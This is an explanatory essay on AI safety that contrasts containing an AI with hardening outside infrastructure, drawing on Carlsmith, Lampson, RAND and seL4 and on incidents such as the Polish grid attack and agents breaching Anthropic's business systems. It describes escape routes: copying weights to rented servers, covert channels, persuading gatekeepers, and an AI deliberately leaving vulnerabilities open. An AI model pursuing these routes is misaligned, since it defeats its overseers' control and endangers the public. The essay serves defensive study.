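# Containing an AI versus hardening the world around it

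## What is the difference between containing an AI and hardening the world?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly write and run programs, use websites and operate other software, often for long stretches without a person's help. A system that can act in these ways can do damage, either because its training left it with aims that nobody intended or because somebody told it to. Much of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such damage, works on the AI itself, but containment and hardening work on its surroundings. Containment restricts what an AI system can reach or affect from the place where it runs. Hardening makes the software, infrastructure and institutions of the outside world resistant to attack, whoever the attacker is.

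### An attack on a power grid, step by step

Suppose something in an AI's training or instructions steers it towards cutting off a region's electricity. The AI runs on its developer's servers, and the switches it would have to open are in substations a few hundred kilometres away. The attempt could fail at many points in between.

An AI's attempt to attack an electrical substation could end in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The AI may write and run an attack program there, but the program will have no connection to a substation. If the developer has given the AI tools that reach outside the sandbox, such as a web browser or an email account, the permissions on those tools may still block the attack. People or other programs may also be monitoring the AI, with the power to stop it. Developers also protect the model weights,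 the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so an AI that sent its own weights to a rented computer could keep running there without the developer's restrictions. This is one reason developers try to keep the weights where neither the model nor a thief can copy them.

Now suppose that all of this fails, and the AI has escaped onto the internet but has not yet caused a blackout. It needs computers to run on, and the companies that rent out computing may notice it and cut it off. It also needs a way into the grid operator's network, either a login or a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what it should not). The operator may have fixed the vulnerability with a patch (a change to the software), but a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. For the most important programs, the makers might also have used formal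 verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification of what it must and must not do. From the operator's office network, the AI still has to reach the controllers that run the equipment. If it reaches them, the grid still has protection relays, which detect and isolate faults, as well as spare capacity and people on shift.

People have carried out a real attack that resembles the later part of this journey. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer attacks, they damaged controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. The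 investigators thought that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked the attackers' destructive program.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators kept the outage short by responding quickly, and no customer lost heating.

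CERT Polska also found an unused defence. The maker of the controllers at most of the farms had added a feature that checks whether new software is genuine, but owners had to switch it on, and nobody had done so on the devices that had it. The feature also had a vulnerability, and the farms were all running software older than the version that fixed it.

In the imagined case, containment covers everything up to the edge of the developer's network, and hardening covers everything after it. Nothing an AI company does to its own servers would have made a difference in Poland, but the spare capacity, the security software and the staff would also have helped somewhat against an AI. The attackers in Poland were not superhuman, though, and how much these defenses would have helped against an AI depends on how good it is.

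### Options, guards and bars

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "option control" for making sure that an AI has no good way to go "rogue", or at least has fewer and worse ways. He argues that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, so a defender can work on either.

Limiting an AI's capabilities is a separate approach from containment and hardening. An AI that knew nothing about industrial equipment could not black out a region, even with open access to a substation. Developers can test for such knowledge, leave it out of training and perhaps remove it afterwards, although a model may work out the missing knowledge from other material. This protection already looks weak for the grid. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial control systems in an isolated laboratory, and Townsend (2026), in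 *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the network's edge, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. These results may not hold in a working utility, which has its own staff and oddities. Still, a week later Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, warned that the operators of critical infrastructure were running out of time.

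Carlsmith divides an AI's environment into local and broader parts. The local environment is roughly the setting in which the developer intends the AI to run: its servers, tools and permissions. The broader environment is the rest of the world. His standard example of improving the local environment is tighter security inside an AI company, so that a model cannot copy itself out. For the broader environment, he suggests better international coordination, so that the world's response to an escaped AI limits the damage.

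He also divides the environment by the kind of protection, using a prison as an analogy. Guards watch the prisoners and react to what they do, while bars are passive. In an AI's environment, the guards are the oversight processes, whether carried out by people or programs, and the bars are all the fixed barriers. Combining this division with the one by place gives four types of defence.

| | Guards (oversight) | Bars (fixed barriers) |
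|---|---|---|
| **Local environment** | Automated review of the AI's outputs at the developer | Few tools and communication channels; protected weights; formally verified software |
| **Broader environment** | Monitoring of computing use worldwide for signs of an escaped AI | Stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity; infrastructure that refuses unauthorised access |

The examples are Carlsmith's. He uses "hardening" for work on either environment, but the definition above limits it to the world outside, which makes the contrast with containment easier to follow.

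Guards only need to recognise an attack while it is happening, whereas whoever designs the bars has to think of every route in advance, which Carlsmith considers substantially harder. But checking each action takes effort, and guards can be too few or too slow. Each makes up for some of the other's weakness, since bars that hold only for a while still give the guards time. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the American think tank RAND hope this will work even against an AI far more capable than people. They do not expect perfect containment, but hypothesise that good bars could force the attacker to use more time and computing power, and so raise the chance that somebody notices. Time alone is not enough, though. At the large Polish plant, the first signs of an intruder date from several months before the attempt at destruction.

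Where a safeguard is placed also matters because it determines who has to act. A developer can decide that every action its AI takes will go through a certain review, and can enforce that decision. But nobody can ensure, to use Carlsmith's example, that no world leader would ever help a rogue AI. The same difference applies to smaller measures. A company can take away a model's web browser this afternoon, but replacing the controllers in every substation is beyond any single company.

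Containment stops an AI at the source, while hardening the world stops it when it tries to do harm. Containment covers one AI, for as long as whoever runs it keeps the restrictions in place. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, anybody with enough computing power can run a copy without the restrictions. Hardening protects against that copy too, and against criminals who use no AI at all, but somebody has to build defences at every point where serious harm is possible.

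### A different use of "local" and "global"

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls a solution local if it affects only one AI, and global if it affects any AI that might appear anywhere in the world. Containment, for which "boxing" is an older name, is local in that paper's sense. So is alignment, the attempt to give an AI the right aims, because aligning one system does not change the others.

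Their global solutions fall into four groups. In the first, nobody builds advanced AI, because a ban or something else prevents it. In the second, the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) stops anyone from making another. In the third, many AIs keep one another in check, like a police force. In the fourth, people enhance themselves with AI or become part of it, so there is no separate machine to fear.

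Carlsmith distinguishes local from global measures by where they act, while Turchin and colleagues distinguish them by how many AIs they cover. A treaty that obliged every developer on Earth to keep its models in sandboxes would be local by Carlsmith's definition, because the sandboxes are where the AIs run, but global by Turchin and colleagues' definition. They write that an international agreement is one way a local solution could reach the global level. Hardening is not one of their four groups, although a power grid that could withstand any AI would meet their requirement for a global solution for that one target.

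They draw the line because a safety method that cannot spread beyond one AI cannot determine how things go for the world, since other AIs may appear that lack it. This applies to containment, because a developer that perfectly sandboxes its own models leaves its competitors' models as dangerous as before.

### How both differ from alignment

Alignment changes an AI's goals, so an aligned AI would not cut the power even if it had a valid login to every substation in the country. Containment prevents an AI that might otherwise cut the power from being able to.

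In Carlsmith's simple model, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. The rogue option's appeal depends partly on the world, above all on the chance of success, and partly on the AI's motives: how much it wants the power it would gain, and how much it dislikes the means it would have to use and the consequences of failure. Alignment works on the motives, while containment and hardening hold them fixed and lower the chance of success. Even an imperfect barrier helps in this model, because an AI that expects to fail has less reason to try.

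One can also make cooperation more attractive to an AI without changing its motives, for instance by offering it something it values in return. Carlsmith counts this as option control too, but it involves no barrier, so it is neither containment nor hardening.

Containment and hardening are appealing in practice because they can work even when alignment has failed and nobody knows it. Alignment, in turn, covers routes that no one thought to block. But if alignment means only that an AI does what its user intends, an aligned AI could still help a saboteur cause a blackout. If the saboteur runs the model on private machines, no developer can contain it, and protection depends on how well the grid can withstand an attack. Carlsmith recommends working on both an AI's motives and its options as far as possible, and treating them as layers of defence.

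### Where the line blurs

Carlsmith concedes that local and broader measures can be hard to tell apart, particularly when the AI's intended environment is unclear or very wide. He keeps the distinction because that environment is specific and limited in many ordinary cases, though the exceptions are common enough to need some thought.

Securing the developer's own network is containment, because the network surrounds the AI. But the network also holds the model's weights, which a foreign intelligence service may want to steal. A server patch that obstructs a misaligned model trying to escape also obstructs those outside attackers, so it looks like hardening too. Carlsmith lists the protection of weights under the local environment. This is a good way to classify it, because the developer can install the patch on its own authority, while systems outside its network belong to many other owners,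 who may not know about the model.

The distinction is harder to apply to an agent on the open internet. If an AI answers email, books travel and buys things for its user, much of the internet is its intended environment, and almost nothing it touches is clearly outside. Its developer can still cap its spending or withhold certain passwords, but those limits no longer enclose it, and whether it can damage a website depends mostly on how well the website is built.

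An AI can be given access to the systems that hardening is meant to protect, even the power grid. According to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them harden the grid by finding vulnerabilities and modeling how critical systems depend on one another. An AI doing this work may handle a list of the grid's weak points, and Carlsmith warns that an AI with bad motives, assigned to strengthen a system, might leave some of the holes open on purpose. Because the grid is also a possible target for such an AI, whoever employs it has to contain it there while the hardening is still unfinished.

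## How is an AI contained, and what must hold for that to work?

Programmers were trying to contain programs long before AI was capable enough to worry about. In the early 1970s, many customers shared one large computer, and a customer might want to run someone else's program on confidential data. The customer could already stop the program from opening other files. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner, which he called the confinement problem. Unlike a malfunction, which shows up as wrong answers, a leak generally leaves no sign.

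### Channels nobody meant as channels

Some leaks on Lampson's list are easy to imagine. The program could save a file where its owner will find it, or send the owner a message. Others use things that exist for another purpose. The owner gets a copy of the bill for each run, so the program can encode information in the bill. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, while a second program on the same computer measures the changes in performance. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. The signal may be very faint, but with the right encoding a message will get through as long as the effect on the machine is not zero. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption to the list.

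Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks. Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk involves the supervisor, the program that runs the whole machine (now called the operating system). He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if they are confined too, or if the customer trusts them. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the supervisor blocks every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

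He still thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible. For bills and covert channels, he proposed that the customer decide what goes into them and the supervisor enforce that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. He warned that this might be inefficient. If the customer could accept a small leak, a less demanding option was to limit how much information the channel could carry.

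Such a limit protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, and the defenders have limited the covert channels to ten bits per second. Leaking the weights would take about 25,000 years, but a 100-bit password would take only ten seconds.

Lampson's solution fits an AI poorly in one respect. An AI's answers are a legitimate channel, like the bill, but the customer cannot decide their contents in advance, because a customer who knew the answer would not need to ask. Anyone containing an AI therefore has to leave at least one wide channel open to a person.

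### Early designs

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "Oracle AI", which would affect the world only by answering questions. They discussed confining it physically, restricting the information it received, and resetting it after each question to stop it building up knowledge of the people it talked to. Lampson had similarly taken for granted that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The people who read its answers can act on them, and a capable AI might manipulate those people.

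In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy called for sandbox software that researchers could use to study intelligent programs safely. They said it should guard against information leaks, cyberattacks from inside the container, and social engineering, which means tricking or persuading people into giving access.

Developers now sell AI systems that do much more than answer questions. An agent that repairs software has to run programs, remember what it did an hour ago and often download things. The containment layers described below come from ordinary computer security, and developers have had to adapt them to systems that need these abilities.

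### The layers, and what each one relies on

The most drastic layer is physical isolation. If a computer has no network connection and sits in a locked room, nothing on it can reach the internet directly, whatever flaws the software has. This still relies on the hardware, and on the people who bring data in and carry results out. It is also awkward for large models, which run on many chips that have to communicate, so the isolated area may have to be a whole data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility of roughly this kind for running trained models. It would have limited connectivity, fixed software, restricted physical access and as few features as possible. RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build one today, but recommends such centres only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable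 for most other work.

Isolation can also be done in software. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007) divides software isolation into virtual machines and sandboxes. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The program inside has a simulated disk, memory and perhaps network card, and a supervising program called a hypervisor controls what real equipment, if any, they connect to. Sandboxes are lighter and let the program use the real operating system, but refuse most of its requests. Both methods can keep a program away from other people's files and processes, but they fail if the hypervisor or operating system has a vulnerability that the program can exploit. They also usually leave several programs sharing one processor, which makes Lampson's covert channels possible again.

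With today's agents, the sandbox often surrounds only part of the AI. The model's weights are on one set of servers, and its commands run on another machine, inside the sandbox. If a command gets out of the sandbox, the AI can affect things its developer meant to protect, but its weights are still on their original servers. To copy itself, the AI would also have to get into those servers.

Network limits restrict which other computers a sandboxed program can contact. A developer can block all traffic or allow only a short list of addresses, such as a library of standard software that programmers download from. The list blocks direct contact with everything else, but the developer then relies on every service on it, because one that forwards messages or has a vulnerability can give the program a route to the rest of the internet. Under Lampson's relaxed rule, if a confined program can call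 an untrusted service, that service must be confined too.

Permissions matter most for an agent that is supposed to reach real systems. An agent that sorts invoices has to read them but not pay them, so its account should not be able to move money. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains that the more access an agent has, and the higher the stakes of its setting, the more harm it can do by making a mistake or exceeding its instructions. Limiting permissions works only if somebody has correctly worked out what the task requires. A permission can be used for harm as well as for its intended purpose, so an agent that may edit a bank's software to remove flaws can also introduce them.

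The last layer of containment protects the weights. Developers can encrypt them, let only a few people and programs handle them, and cap how much data can leave the servers. The cap works for the reason the terabyte example showed. Because the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, this layer relies on the staff who have access, the chip makers and the decryption software.

AI control refers to safety measures designed to work even if the AI is trying to defeat them. People who work on it assume that a model may be hostile, so they do not have to settle whether it is. They rely mainly on limited permissions, which reduce the damage a hostile model could do, and on monitoring, which is meant to catch it in time. Monitoring requires behaviour that a person or another program can interpret. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026)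 reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make frontier models (the most capable ones) possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

### Keeping thieves out

All these layers restrict the AI. The developer also needs to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, because it cannot recall a stolen copy from somebody else's computer the way it can cancel a customer's account.

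Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND worked out what protecting model weights from theft would involve in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways someone might steal them and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, or attacking whoever is easiest |
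| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

The scale is useful because calling a company "secure" means little without naming the attacker. A company at level 3 may have excellent security by commercial standards and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service determined to steal them.

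In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup founded a few months earlier, tested part of the outer defences at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. Cathedral's AI agents got in within 12 hours, through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

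Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said the agents had reached a limited set of business systems, not the model weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software without success (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day.

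The two companies also disagree about what the test means. In its draft report, Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security consequences, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft and thought the researchers had found significant problems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. He thought outside software was a hard problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have handled it better.

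Both accounts can be largely true. If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, its own software held up better than the products it had bought. But an attacker seeking the weights could start with salary records and internal messages, which could help them decide which employee to bribe or impersonate. An unnamed US official told the *Washington Post* that if a group of beginners could do this, China might not be far behind. That inference from business systems to state espionage is a long step, and the beginners had raised $160 million. The test provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could keep its weights from a level 5 attacker, because nobody in it got near them.

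Spies can also work in person. Tangermann mentions an October arrest over the alleged bugging of an executive conference room at OpenAI.

A thief can also do harm by using a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at hacking. Unauthorised use is less serious than stolen weights in one respect, since the developer can end it once somebody notices. One specialist whom Fortune interviewed reasoned that if an online forum could get access, China must already have had it. That is a guess, but a developer planning its security would be unwise to assume that China had no access.

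### Could anyone prove that the walls hold?

Most of the layers rely on software that may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. Formal verification could remove some of that uncertainty. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND examined in a June 2026 study whether such mathematical methods, known as formal methods, could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. RAND's design for secure data centres already includes formal methods for the most important components.

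Verifying all of that infrastructure would be an enormous job, but a developer could start with the hypervisor and the program that releases the weights, because so much depends on them. seL4, a small operating-system core, already has such a proof.

A proof would cover only what its specification mentions. Suppose engineers correctly prove that one program can never read another's memory. The first program could still learn something from how busy the processor is, because the specification left out timing. This is the same difficulty Lampson raised, that somebody has to list the channels first. A proof about the hypervisor also wouldn't have helped with the sales software at Anthropic, or with an employee who connects the wrong cable.

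### What has to stay true

Even very good walls protect the world only under some assumptions about the people who build and run them.

Containment works only if every developer of a dangerous system contains it and none of them publishes the weights. Governments could try to extend containment to all developers. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capability, and to prepare ways of verifying them. A rule would have to cover developers in both countries, and then any others who caught up.

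A company has to contain every copy of its AI. Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes when a program runs, not a property of the program itself. The same weights may serve customers behind several safeguards, help employees behind fewer, and run in a test with some safeguards deliberately removed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic left out the extra safeguards that its public models have so researchers could measure the underlying models' abilities. The copy with the fewest safeguards may therefore be the one somebody has asked to hack something.

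Containment also depends on nobody making a serious mistake. In the tests that Axios described, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test environments connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break through a barrier to reach it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents that summer partly to "a failure of operational security", along with problems in the models' own behaviour.

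Small chances of a mistake add up when there are many environments. Imagine a developer running 1,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of a serious lapse. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(1,000 × 365) ≈ 31%.

The numbers are invented, and most lapses would do no harm, because the AI would have to notice the opening and use it. But a developer that runs ten times as many environments needs each one to be about ten times as reliable to keep the total risk the same.

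Finally, the people in charge must not release the AI or give it access that defeats the containment. Most people who connect an AI to something do so because the connection is useful. An agent would finish sooner with internet access, for example, or a customer wants it connected to the payroll. In one of the incidents that Anthropic discussed, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a test. Discussions of this condition usually focus instead on the AI persuading someone to release it, partly because of the AI-box experiments, in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out.

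### The price in usefulness

Nearly every layer of containment reduces the work an AI can do, because it restricts what the AI can reach. If a developer resets a model after each question, it cannot work on a week-long project. Without a network connection, it cannot look up today's prices or install the software it needs. In 1973, Lampson expected enforcement to be inefficient. Later researchers found that closing the ordinary storage channels slows a computer only slightly, while closing covert channels can slow it unreasonably.

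Monitoring also costs money. Developers can afford to review every action lightly or some actions thoroughly, but Carlsmith notes that a company that reviewed every action thoroughly would be at a competitive disadvantage. He expects abundant computing power to help a lot, if developers have automated reviewers they can trust.

Containment can also delay a model. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking before the release, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) instead describes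 a delay of at least six weeks to the training. The difference matters for containment because the developer's staff may still use a model whose public release is delayed, while a model that has not been trained needs no containment. Either way, six weeks is a long delay when competitors release new models every few weeks.

Containment reduces the usefulness of some models more than others. A model that looks for flaws in a copy of a program may work almost as well without internet access, while a personal assistant that books travel would be nearly useless. A developer that imposes one level of containment on all its models will probably either restrict the assistant too much for it to do its job or restrict the flaw-finding model too little.

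### Should containment be the main strategy?

Some people think containment deserves priority over alignment. Their best argument is that containment is a clearer task, because an engineer can check whether a machine has a network connection, but nobody can yet examine a model's internals and check whether its motives are good. They also argue that imperfect containment is still useful, since it might delay an escape by a year, whereas an AI with almost the right goals might be a catastrophe. They think developers can guard against manipulation by training staff to resist it, rotating them, and making sure that nobody who talks to the AI has the power to release it. They answer concerns about cost by arguing that even an AI that only gives advice would be enormously valuable, and that governments could require containment, as they require safety measures at nuclear plants.

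I think the point about checking is right, at least for the simpler layers. The point about degrees is weaker. Partial alignment also helps in degrees, because an AI that is less inclined to attack will look for fewer gaps. Partial containment can also fail all at once. If the weights get out after a year, containment has still delayed their escape by a year, but it may be impossible to restore.

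The nuclear comparison gives a different reason for hope, since governments do sometimes impose expensive safety rules on a profitable industry. But AI is harder to inspect than a reactor, because people can copy a model onto a hard disk that inspectors may not find. Guarding one oracle that answers a few questions a week is manageable, but a commercial model answers millions of people, and each use is another chance for something to go wrong.

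Carlsmith describes the problem of superhuman strategies, which are plans that people could not have thought of in advance, or could not recognise as dangerous while an AI was carrying them out. Rotating the guards and checking the cables may not be enough to stop such plans, because nobody knows what to check for. He thinks good barriers could still work in principle, but expects that defenders would need help building them from other systems with superhuman abilities, and would have to be able to trust those systems.

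He therefore sees the most promise in restricting AIs that are useful but not yet superintelligent. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which an AI cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions in place, but can still greatly improve people's ability to deal with the next AI. He thinks developers will probably also need a mature science of giving AIs safe motives by the time they build superintelligence.

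The most defensible version of the argument, it seems to me, makes containment the main protection for a limited period, and mostly for models in testing or in use inside a company, where few people need access and strict limits disrupt the least work. Anthropic's misconfigured tests were in that setting, so developers apparently still have easy improvements to make there. The plan also requires developers to spend the period on safety work. A developer that used its contained models mainly to build stronger ones would soon need better containment and have less time to develop it.

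## What would have to be hardened, and how?

Even perfect containment restrains only the AI being contained. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expected knowledge of how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which they mean AI that exceeds people at every intellectual task) to spread quickly, even if the first such system never got out. Somebody would then build another and release it. Rules limit a released AGI only where other systems enforce them, and a system cannot enforce rules if an intruder can take over its computer. The three concluded that a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyberattack.

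Today's cyberattacks are a small part of what an AGI could do, so a defence against everything an AGI could do would also stop today's attacks. Secure software is therefore necessary, but it is not enough, because a country with flawless software could still lose people to a new biological virus or a forged order.

According to Peterson and colleagues, computer scientists have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, so ignorance is not the main obstacle. The difficulty is that an economy worth trillions of dollars already runs on systems built without them. A young company has little reason to pay for unusual security while attackers prefer bigger targets, and once it becomes a big target, it can afford to manage the problem without solving it. They expected that even after a disaster, most of the new money would go to familiar methods that do not work, because those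 count as best practice.

They suggested learning from earthquake zones, where building codes make owners reinforce old buildings when they renovate, so that the whole stock gets safer without being demolished. Their first priority, by a wide margin, was better-protected software for the power grid. They also warned that, before AGI, attack software would discover new vulnerabilities in a target while attacking it. Given the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model, that forecast looks about right.

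### Proof for everything?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to go much further and prove safety properties of the digital, physical and social systems that an AI could touch. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and the paper mentions a checker that is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a proof, as long as they trust the small program that checks it.

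Their main tool is the "provable contract", a rule that secure hardware checks before a machine acts. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. Under their proposal, design software would not produce anything without a proof that it was safe for humans. Chips in data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without their own safety proofs. They would harden nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

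They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable attacker may find it. This reasoning is reasonable for a system described completely in mathematics. But the proof might be too long for anyone to find, and the description might not match the real machine.

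Software is the easiest case for their programme because a program is already close to a mathematical object. Even for software, two alternatives to proof take less work.

### Patching, rewriting and proving

Most software security today consists of fixing flaws one at a time. Somebody finds a flaw, the maker writes and tests a patch, and every owner has to install it. In 2014, for example, two groups of researchers independently found Heartbleed, a missing check in a library that many computers used for encryption. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, note that an attacker could use the flaw to extract secret keys without leaving a trace, so owners could not tell whether their keys had been stolen.

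Patching works on existing software without a redesign, but the number of flaws makes it difficult. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, an operating system with 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. Most are probably useless to an attacker, but nobody knows which ones, or how many bugs remain after the latest patch. AI can help defenders find bugs faster, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but it can help attackers find them faster too.

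Installation is slower still in some industries. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* (2026) gives several reasons. Regulators control software updates for medical devices, and some equipment has to stay compatible with products from other companies that have no incentive to help. If a system has to run without interruption, its owner may find an intruder more tolerable in the short term than downtime. The Polish wind and solar farms attacked in December 2025 were all running outdated software.

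Rewriting a program in a different language can remove a whole class of flaw, including flaws nobody has found. Many vulnerabilities come from mistakes with memory. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and then copies in a longer input, the excess overwrites the neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses that excess carefully can get the computer to run it as instructions. Fisher and colleagues describe how two researchers used this method on a car in 2011. The researchers made a version of a song that played perfectly on a PC, but on the car's CD player it overflowed the reserved space and let them run their own code.

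A memory-safe language prevents this mistake, either by checking each use of memory while the program runs or by rejecting the faulty program before it runs. It doesn't prevent bad design decisions, so a memory-safe payroll program can still let the wrong person approve a payment.

Rewriting a program can also lose behavior that nobody documented. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to pay for wholesale AI-generated replacements of popular software, because the knowledge of what the software should do is scattered across old emails and bug reports. Even the operators may not know everything it does. Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher, replied that this will matter less in the long run. His example is a control program in a nuclear plant whose designers retired long ago. Engineers could painstakingly reconstruct what the program was for, but Chlipala expects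 AI to redesign the entire plant from the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. That might be the right way to build a new plant, but it will not help an operator who has to protect an existing one next year.

Formal verification takes the most work and gives the strongest result. An engineer writes a mathematical specification and a model of how the programming language or processor behaves. A person or an AI then constructs a proof that every possible run of the program meets the specification, and another program checks each step. The proof covers every input, including ones no attacker has thought of yet, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried.

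Rewriting a program in a safe language differs only in degree from proving it correct, because the language's automatic checks already prove modest facts about the program. Fisher and colleagues describe a range of methods. At one end, Facebook's Infer tool can process millions of lines of code and checks a change in under ten minutes, but it rules out only two kinds of error. At the other end, specialists can prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires, though in 2017 this was feasible only up to roughly 100,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues recommend saving the more demanding methods for programs that many others depend on, such as operating-system kernels, hypervisors and encryption software.

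### A proved kernel and a helicopter

The best-known program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part with full power over the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel reduced to the minimum. seL4 keeps programs apart and controls which ones may communicate. Everything else, from file storage to networking, runs outside it with fewer privileges.

The Australian group Trustworthy Systems built the kernel and completed the first proof in 2009. According to the group's *Proof Statistics* page, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. Testing and student projects found 16 bugs before the main verification work began, and the verification found another 144.

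That first proof showed that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. The group later proved that the specification prevents one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. They also proved, for some processors, that the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, had introduced no errors.

All of this assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes and that the boot code and the remaining assembly code are correct. Heiser adds that the proof still applies only when the kernel uses a single processor core. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also excludes timing channels, the leaks through a program's speed that worried Lampson in 1973.

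These exclusions have mattered in practice. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Since then, small defects have appeared in every category of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware. This is good evidence that proof prevents defects, because the verified and unverified parts belong to the same project. It also suggests that an attacker would look for flaws in the unverified code and the hardware assumptions.

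A secure kernel does not automatically make a secure machine. DARPA, a US military research agency, tested whether it could help make one in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, first on a small quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The agency hired a red team, professional hackers who test a system by attacking it, and gave them full access to the source code and design documents. It allowed only remote attacks because a remote attacker can strike many machines at once, which is also the main worry with an AI.

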